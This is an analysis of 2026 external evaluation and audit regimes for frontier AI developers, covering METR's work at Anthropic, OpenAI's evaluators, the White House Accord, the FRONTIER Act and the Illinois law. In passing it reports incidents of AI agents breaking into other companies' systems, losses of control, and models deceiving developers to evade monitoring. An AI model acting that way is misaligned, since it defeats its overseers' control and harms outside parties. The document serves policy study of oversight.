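The two accounts of the dismissals may overlap. An employee who gave an evaluator material outside the agreed scope could have broken an information policy through that same communication. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the employees shared and what OpenAI had authorised, and neither side's public statements make that clear. Fair or not, the dismissals affect other staff, because an employee deciding whether to tell an assessor about a problem has now seen three safety colleagues lose their jobs in a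 dispute over sensitive information.

When OpenAI announced its assessors a month later, Korbak said Altman's promise of employee-like access had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

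Mowshowitz is less critical. He welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. He still concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He adds that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge, which had gone further.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both statements may be true, but a month earlier Anthropic had given METR much wider access, also without standards to work from. OpenAI could more plausibly defend its terms as a pilot. Anthropic also gives most of its evaluators far less access than it gives METR.

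### METR's report on acceleration at Anthropic

METR's most revealing work inside a developer so far was a study, from 12 August to 29 October, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the project began well before the embedded programme and was not part of it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Its redaction terms were also looser than the programme's, allowing Anthropic to remove any non-public information.

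The subject matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could develop dangerous abilities faster than it can prepare for them. Outsiders have little means of measuring this, since most of the relevant work happens inside a few companies. METR devoted about two and a half full-time staff to the task, or some 27 person-weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

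The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale so that researchers can compare models over time. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of method. With other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because the calculation understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

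Taking the other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Not everyone on the team agreed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could share more detailed estimates.

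METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled, this could mean that AI added 80% of the old rate and other causes added 20%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Ruling that out makes AI assistance a more likely explanation, but others remain possible, such as better ideas or more staff. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

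Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported a far larger effect, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In its *Featured Research*, METR describes a survey of 349 technical workers who reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and it warns that even this may be too high. Research may also speed up less than individual tasks do, because an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

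Access made a clear difference to the main estimate because METR could include three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would be consistent with Anthropic's models making one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise improving at the old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

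### What Anthropic removed

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

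Even with redactions, the report was awkward for Anthropic because it said the company was speeding up, just after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. METR said Anthropic shared more than the project had originally called for, according to HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*.

The redactions prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning. METR said it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, which is perhaps the most consequential claim in the report, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. An outside researcher who suspects that a shortage of chips or good training data will soon slow progress can't see why METR disagrees. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public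 would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had warned about this in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argued that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because other accountants know roughly what checks the auditor did. AI evaluators are still working out what to check, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find the mistakes. She also complained that developers rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could verify. OpenAI's four claims for Apollo are an improvement in that respect, even if the access is narrow.

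McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but it also fits Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons. A second evaluator with access to the full report could judge whether each redaction was necessary, without publishing anything.

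The embedded programme could produce a fuller report on the same subject. Anthropic has promised METR's six-person team that it will redact only within narrow categories. Press accounts of those categories don't mention training methods or computing power, but they give only examples, and Anthropic's October announcement named compute and training information as commercially sensitive. If the team tries to publish such information, Anthropic's response will show how narrow the categories are.

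### The two versions of the August risk report

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

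The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess. But a reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.3, and had no way to learn that the company considered a factor of 2 plausible. Anthropic could have corrected that impression without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

The difference also affected how to interpret Anthropic's safety policy, which sets thresholds for how much AI has sped up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' November report, Cotra went further and said Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".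 Neither opinion binds Anthropic, which wrote the policy and decides for itself when a model has reached a threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February. METR agreed that the risk was very low but said Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response and published a second review covering the anticipated changes. METR could not require a revision, though its freedom to publish the original criticism presumably helped.

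### Why developers accept evaluators and limit them

A developer that wants people to believe its claims about secret models needs someone else to see those models, so Anthropic and OpenAI have a motive to invite evaluators even without a legal duty. Competition adds to that motive. Once Amodei had promised employee-level access, Altman would have looked worse by comparison if he had stayed silent, particularly after the Hugging Face breach. The companies also depend on researchers who could work elsewhere, and Amodei's essay came after people worried about the technology had left Anthropic. In the earlier model, the pledges raised *s*, what a company loses by refusing, but a company could avoid much of that loss by making the promise and settling the terms later.

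Evaluators may also reduce the pressure for legislation. CNA reports that AI companies present external evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and supports voluntary evaluation. Critics compare this to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. The comparison is a little unfair to METR, which has published findings unfavorable to its hosts, but developers choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement.

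The companies limit access mainly because they fear leaks. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

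METR works inside both companies, so either might reasonably fear that an evaluator will carry an idea to the other, even unintentionally. Outsiders could also steal information from the evaluator. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it considered both near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Anthropic reduces this risk by issuing evaluators its own laptops, which is better than keeping them away from the evidence.

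Publication terms have varied widely within one year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, but agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions. METR's November report on Anthropic at least stated how much was missing, and the embedded team can also publicly dispute individual cuts. Evaluators have negotiated better terms, but a developer could offer worse ones next time.

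### Who pays, and who can do the work

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers give it access and tokens. This removes the most obvious reason to please developers, but METR still needs their permission to do its most important work, and a developer might not invite it back after a harsh report. Donors also have to keep funding a service that some of the world's most valuable companies use for free. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators needed a viable business model and asked who would support them.

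Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, which would seem to rule Accenture out.

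Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic in that sense, but the consultants who sell Anthropic's products would presumably be unhappy if their colleagues published a damning report about those products. Hugging Face, which is in early discussions with Anthropic, may have a similar problem because its buyer, Nvidia, agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

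Money would not immediately solve the shortage of people. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its programme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

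That objection applies most strongly to a general verdict on whether Anthropic is safe. Two and a half people produced a useful estimate of one quantity in eleven weeks, and a team of six could answer several such questions a year. But Anthropic and OpenAI are drawing on the same few specialists. In the autumn of 2026, METR was embedding a team at Anthropic, finishing its report on acceleration there, investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, and preparing to assess OpenAI's largest training run. Other developers that want outside evaluators will have to wait for these specialists, hire them away, or accept people with less experience.

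## The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own evaluators and negotiated the terms with them. Two national efforts in 2026 aimed to bring outside checks to more of the industry. The first is a one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The second is the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would legally require outside checks and, in its July version, stop states from adding their own.

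### What the six companies promised

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It looks especially for models that help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks or hack into systems on their own. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems. An external auditor or evaluator also checks the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the internal and external reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

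Banks and other regulated companies already manage risk in much this way. The board committee is useful because it gives the external auditor someone to report to besides the managers whose work the auditor has criticised. But the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

The accord also sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It names no auditors and has no rules on their qualifications, independence or methods. Companies don't have to publish the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. The gap she describes is real, though she runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards.

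Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in outside evaluators, but both had promised to do this before they signed, so the accord may not have changed much for them. Progress at Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI is harder to judge because the accord doesn't require them to name an auditor or release a report. Outsiders might not be able to tell a company that had hired a strict auditor from one that had hired nobody.

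The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Congress already had a bill that would do something similar.

### Two different checks

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party. It developed out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

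The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them would have to publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the government about serious incidents. Two further tiers depend on a company's finances over the previous three years, including those of its affiliates:

- A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework.
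- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal licence.

The IVO would judge whether the framework itself and the company's other precautions are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. The Department of Commerce would also set minimum requirements for frameworks.

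| | White House Accord | Annual audit in the bill | IVO assessment in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Six signatories, by promise | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| What the outsider checks | Whether the company's controls work | Whether the company follows its own framework | Whether its precautions are adequate |
| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
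| Independence | No rules | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; pay can't depend on the result | Commerce must find the IVO independent of the AI industry |
| Publication | Not required | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million a day per violation | $1 million a day per violation |

The bill's test for "adequate" is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. At a 6% chance, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely enough to tell 2% from 6%, so two careful IVOs could easily disagree. The developer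 also knows more than the IVO about the benefits and has an incentive to estimate them generously. And a model could pass because it greatly benefits its users, even if other people bear most of the risk.

### Licences, payment and reports

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan explaining its tests, how it would recommend and check fixes, how it would keep up with new technology, and who would do the work. To license an applicant, the under secretary would have to find every part of its plan adequate. Letting applicants propose their own methods makes sense while nobody has settled on the right ones, but it leaves the under secretary with a difficult technical judgment.

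An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment, so a small specialist group could contribute even if it could not assess a whole company itself. The group would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest. A consulting firm with a large business relationship with a developer, such as Accenture with Anthropic, might struggle to show that it is independent of the industry.

The section on IVOs doesn't specify who pays them. The developer would presumably pay, since it hires the IVO, but the bill's rule against linking pay to results appears only in the section on annual audits. The under secretary must write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding disclosure, which could fill the gap. The IVO section also doesn't limit how long an IVO may serve one client, or stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one.

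An IVO would have a right of access to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, subject to narrow confidentiality rules. At least every six months, it would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before the government read it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether they are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

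Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the under secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad. The IVO would have no express right to dispute one, unlike METR under its agreement with Anthropic. But the government could read the full report, so at least one outside body could tell whether the developer had hidden something important.

The bill requires a developer to describe what it has done or plans to do about an IVO's recommendations, but doesn't directly require it to carry them out. The under secretary's rules would determine when a fix becomes mandatory, so much of the IVO's power would depend on those rules.

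Employees might also hesitate to speak to an IVO. DLA Piper reports that the June draft barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, but the July bill has no such clause. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, a right to interview employees may be less useful than it appears.

### Incidents and penalties

The bill defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them;
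- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face breach seems to have done far less harm than that, but it would probably qualify as a loss of control, for which the bill sets no minimum harm. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

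That deadline might have made little difference to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI announced its agents' role a day after discovering it. It would matter more for the other losses of control that California says OpenAI admitted to. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so developers could disagree about which minor escapes they have to report.

Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, cited the OpenAI breakout as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the bill would keep incident reports confidential, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The annual report to Congress would contain only anonymous, combined information. If a developer's agents break into another company, the bill doesn't require the developer to notify that company, and it gives the company no new right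 to sue the developer.

A developer that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe up to $365 million, roughly a fifth of an average year's revenue for a company just above the $5 billion revenue threshold. The biggest developers could afford this more easily, but the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could also ask a court to order them to comply. The bill would thus give *s*, the cost of refusal in the earlier model, a legal source that doesn't depend on customers caring about strangers.

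In an emergency, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. The first order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary could follow it with renewable orders of up to 90 days. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

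### Who should choose the verifier

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer choose any licensed IVO that will take the job. This encourages IVOs to work quickly and hire good people, but also to be lenient. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, said lawmakers there are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

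The bill's main defence is the threat to an IVO's licence. The under secretary must revoke it if models the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a strong reason to put problems in writing, but perhaps a weaker reason to look hard for them, because serious failures are rare. Suppose lax checking raises an IVO's yearly chance of losing its licence from 1% to 2%. It could still expect to keep the licence for decades, so it might choose to be lenient rather than risk losing a major client this year.

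Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes that the government examine models itself at first and later assign verifiers to developers. An assigned verifier would have less reason to please the developer, since the developer couldn't replace it over a harsh report. Government examiners would also learn what a competent assessment looks like before they had to judge anyone else's. But the government would need scarce specialists from the start, and would have to compete for them with developers and groups such as METR. Political appointees could also assign a friendly verifier to a favoured company or a hostile one to a company they disliked.

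Section 5 of the bill already contains part of a compromise, because it lets the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to validate an IVO's findings. The wording seems to allow a different IVO to do it. A developer's chosen IVO would be more careful if it knew that a second one might repeat its work. Congress could go further and let the under secretary assign the first IVO too, which would not require a full government testing staff. With only one or two licensed IVOs, however, the under secretary would have little choice under either approach. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

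### Harms the checks could miss

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside checks could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than people. It cites a New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

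The bill addresses the first danger better than the accord does. The accord names several important threats but leaves each company to decide how to test for them. The bill covers internal use, deception and loss of control, the problems the Hugging Face breach exposed, and it lets the government order a new assessment after an incident.

Neither the accord nor the act does much about more ordinary harms. The IVO assesses catastrophic risk, so it could approve a developer whose chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers or whose model helps fraudsters steal from individuals. The bill leaves states free to protect minors and to regulate businesses that use AI, so states could reduce some of these harms, but federal auditors still wouldn't look for them.

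The third danger depends on how people use a clean report. Under the accord, a company could advertise an outside assessment without revealing how little the assessor had examined. Under the bill, readers would at least see the assessment's scope and any important limits on access. The bill would give developers no immunity from lawsuits, but it would give IVOs a lot. Someone hurt in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct, not just carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt any firm that does this work. But the under secretary would then have to provide most of the discipline that the threat of lawsuits provides in other professions.

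### Why developers might want a federal duty

OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules on 2 June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Developers could have several reasons to support a duty that would cost them money.

The most obvious reason for a federal rule is to have one rule instead of many. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA assumes would come from faster adoption of AI, so the figure is weak evidence of what the laws cost developers. The complaint about having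 many rules is more convincing, because a company that has to give fifty states slightly different safety reports would spend a lot of time on paperwork that makes nobody safer.

A federal duty would also make a clean report more credible. Customers can't easily tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one, but they might trust a licence. And a duty would keep developers that accept scrutiny from being at a disadvantage to those that don't. Anthropic and OpenAI already host evaluators, so a new requirement might cost them less than it would cost a rival that doesn't. The bill limits this advantage by exempting smaller developers from the IVO requirement, but a competitor just above a threshold could still find compliance expensive.

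Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, has been cautious about audits. He told a panel on 1 December that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against which standards, Keith reports. That is a fair request, but a developer that wanted to avoid an audit could also use it to delay one for years.

### Why the administration prefers promises

The Trump administration wants national rules but has mostly opposed demanding ones. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February, a White House office told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to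 publish safety plans and report incidents. It had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate. In March, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

A voluntary accord fits this approach. It needed no vote in Congress and no new agency, and companies can change their methods as the technology changes. It also let the president show that he was acting on AI risk two months after the Hugging Face breach. He may also want to avoid the limits that the FRONTIER Act would place on him. The Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies could challenge those orders in court. An informal agreement leaves more to private negotiation.

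### State power as the price

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone. California's case against OpenAI relies on such laws, so it would probably survive. But if a judge ordered OpenAI to hire an outside monitor, the company might argue that the order was a new audit obligation.

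The ban protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including developers too small to have a federal audit duty. A state could not require catastrophic-risk audits of those developers, even though the federal government wouldn't require them either.

Another problem is that state audit laws, such as those in Illinois and California, could lapse well before anything replaced them. The ban has no delayed start, while annual audits would begin a year after the bill became law. IVO assessments would begin later still, because the under secretary would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable IVO was licensed. The word "new" in the bill might exempt existing laws, but the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, so a court would have to decide. AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far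 but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases.

Other critics oppose the trade even with better timing. When the June draft appeared, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor on state legislation into a ceiling, ArcaMax reported. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers objected to the draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws. Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill's ban covers only three subjects but has no end date, so his objection applies at least as strongly to it.

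The sponsors answered that states would lose power only over functions the federal government was taking on, which is how *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the preemption clause. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors' argument is a reasonable defence of preemption where the federal duty is at least as strong as the state one, but it doesn't justify barring state audits of developers the bill doesn't cover.

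On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. This would meet Carson's main objection but remove much of the bill's appeal to industry, because developers would still face different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, a state requires stricter audits but allows slower incident reports.

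### Where the bill stands

The House sent the July bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes by 1 December and that she might go ahead without him. His hesitation suggests that some Republicans may support the bill only if it includes preemption. Trahan's version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on that subject.

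Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and far more Republicans in both chambers to override a veto by Trump. At the December panel, Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center didn't expect the president to sign one in that time.

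## The Illinois and California audit laws

Illinois and California passed audit laws while Congress argued over a federal audit requirement. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, though it won't license the auditors. California will vet and register auditors but let developers decide whether to hire one.

### Who must have an audit in Illinois

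Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law firm Akerman estimates that this covers perhaps a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A well-funded laboratory with a very capable model but no product to sell yet would not need an audit under the act.

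Each covered company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, which the Act defines using the same casualty and damage thresholds as the federal bill. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use.

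### Does the auditor test whether safety claims are true?

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the Act that contains these duties. In practice, this mostly means checking whether the developer followed its own framework. The Act sets no minimum for how cautious a framework must be.

If a developer promises in its framework to run experimental agents in isolated environments with someone watching them, and then lets them run unwatched, the auditor should report it. If the developer promises only to "consider appropriate isolation", the same conduct could pass the audit. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

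Only one clause makes the truth of safety claims part of the audit. It is in the same part of the Act and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor has to check compliance with it too. An auditor might examine a claim like Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But the ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect that one. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to run its own tests on a model, so an auditor could conclude that a developer honestly believed a claim without finding out whether it was correct.

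An Illinois audit should therefore show whether a developer kept its promises and, less reliably, whether it was honest about risk. It won't show whether the precautions were good enough, which an IVO would assess under the FRONTIER Act.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that no standards exist yet for auditing frontier models, according to the blog anintent. The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which gives little guidance in a field this new. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt any verdict on how dangerous a model is, but it is a weaker objection to a compliance audit, because an auditor can check whether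 a company ran a test it had promised without any new science.

### Independence, access and publication

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest." Owning shares presumably counts, but it is less clear whether earning consulting fees for helping customers use the developer's products does. The Act also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same developer or stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

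The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The Act gives the auditor no express right to interview staff. It protects safety employees who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to the auditor. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, employees might tell the auditor very little.

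Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must also explain what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

However, the state gets the report with the same permitted redactions, so no official could routinely check whether a redaction was justified. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report in an investigation. The Act exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from public records requests, which suggests its drafters expected the state to obtain some. The FRONTIER Act would be stricter because the government would receive an IVO's full report at the same time as the developer.

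The Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face breach would not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

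### What refusing would cost

A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer faces the same limits if it breaks its own framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or fails to report an incident. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act creates no new right for victims to sue.

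The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give for a moderately thorough audit, so skipping the first audit could cost a developer about as much as having it. Refusing a later audit could cost up to $3 million, which is only 0.6% of the revenue of a company that just meets the threshold.

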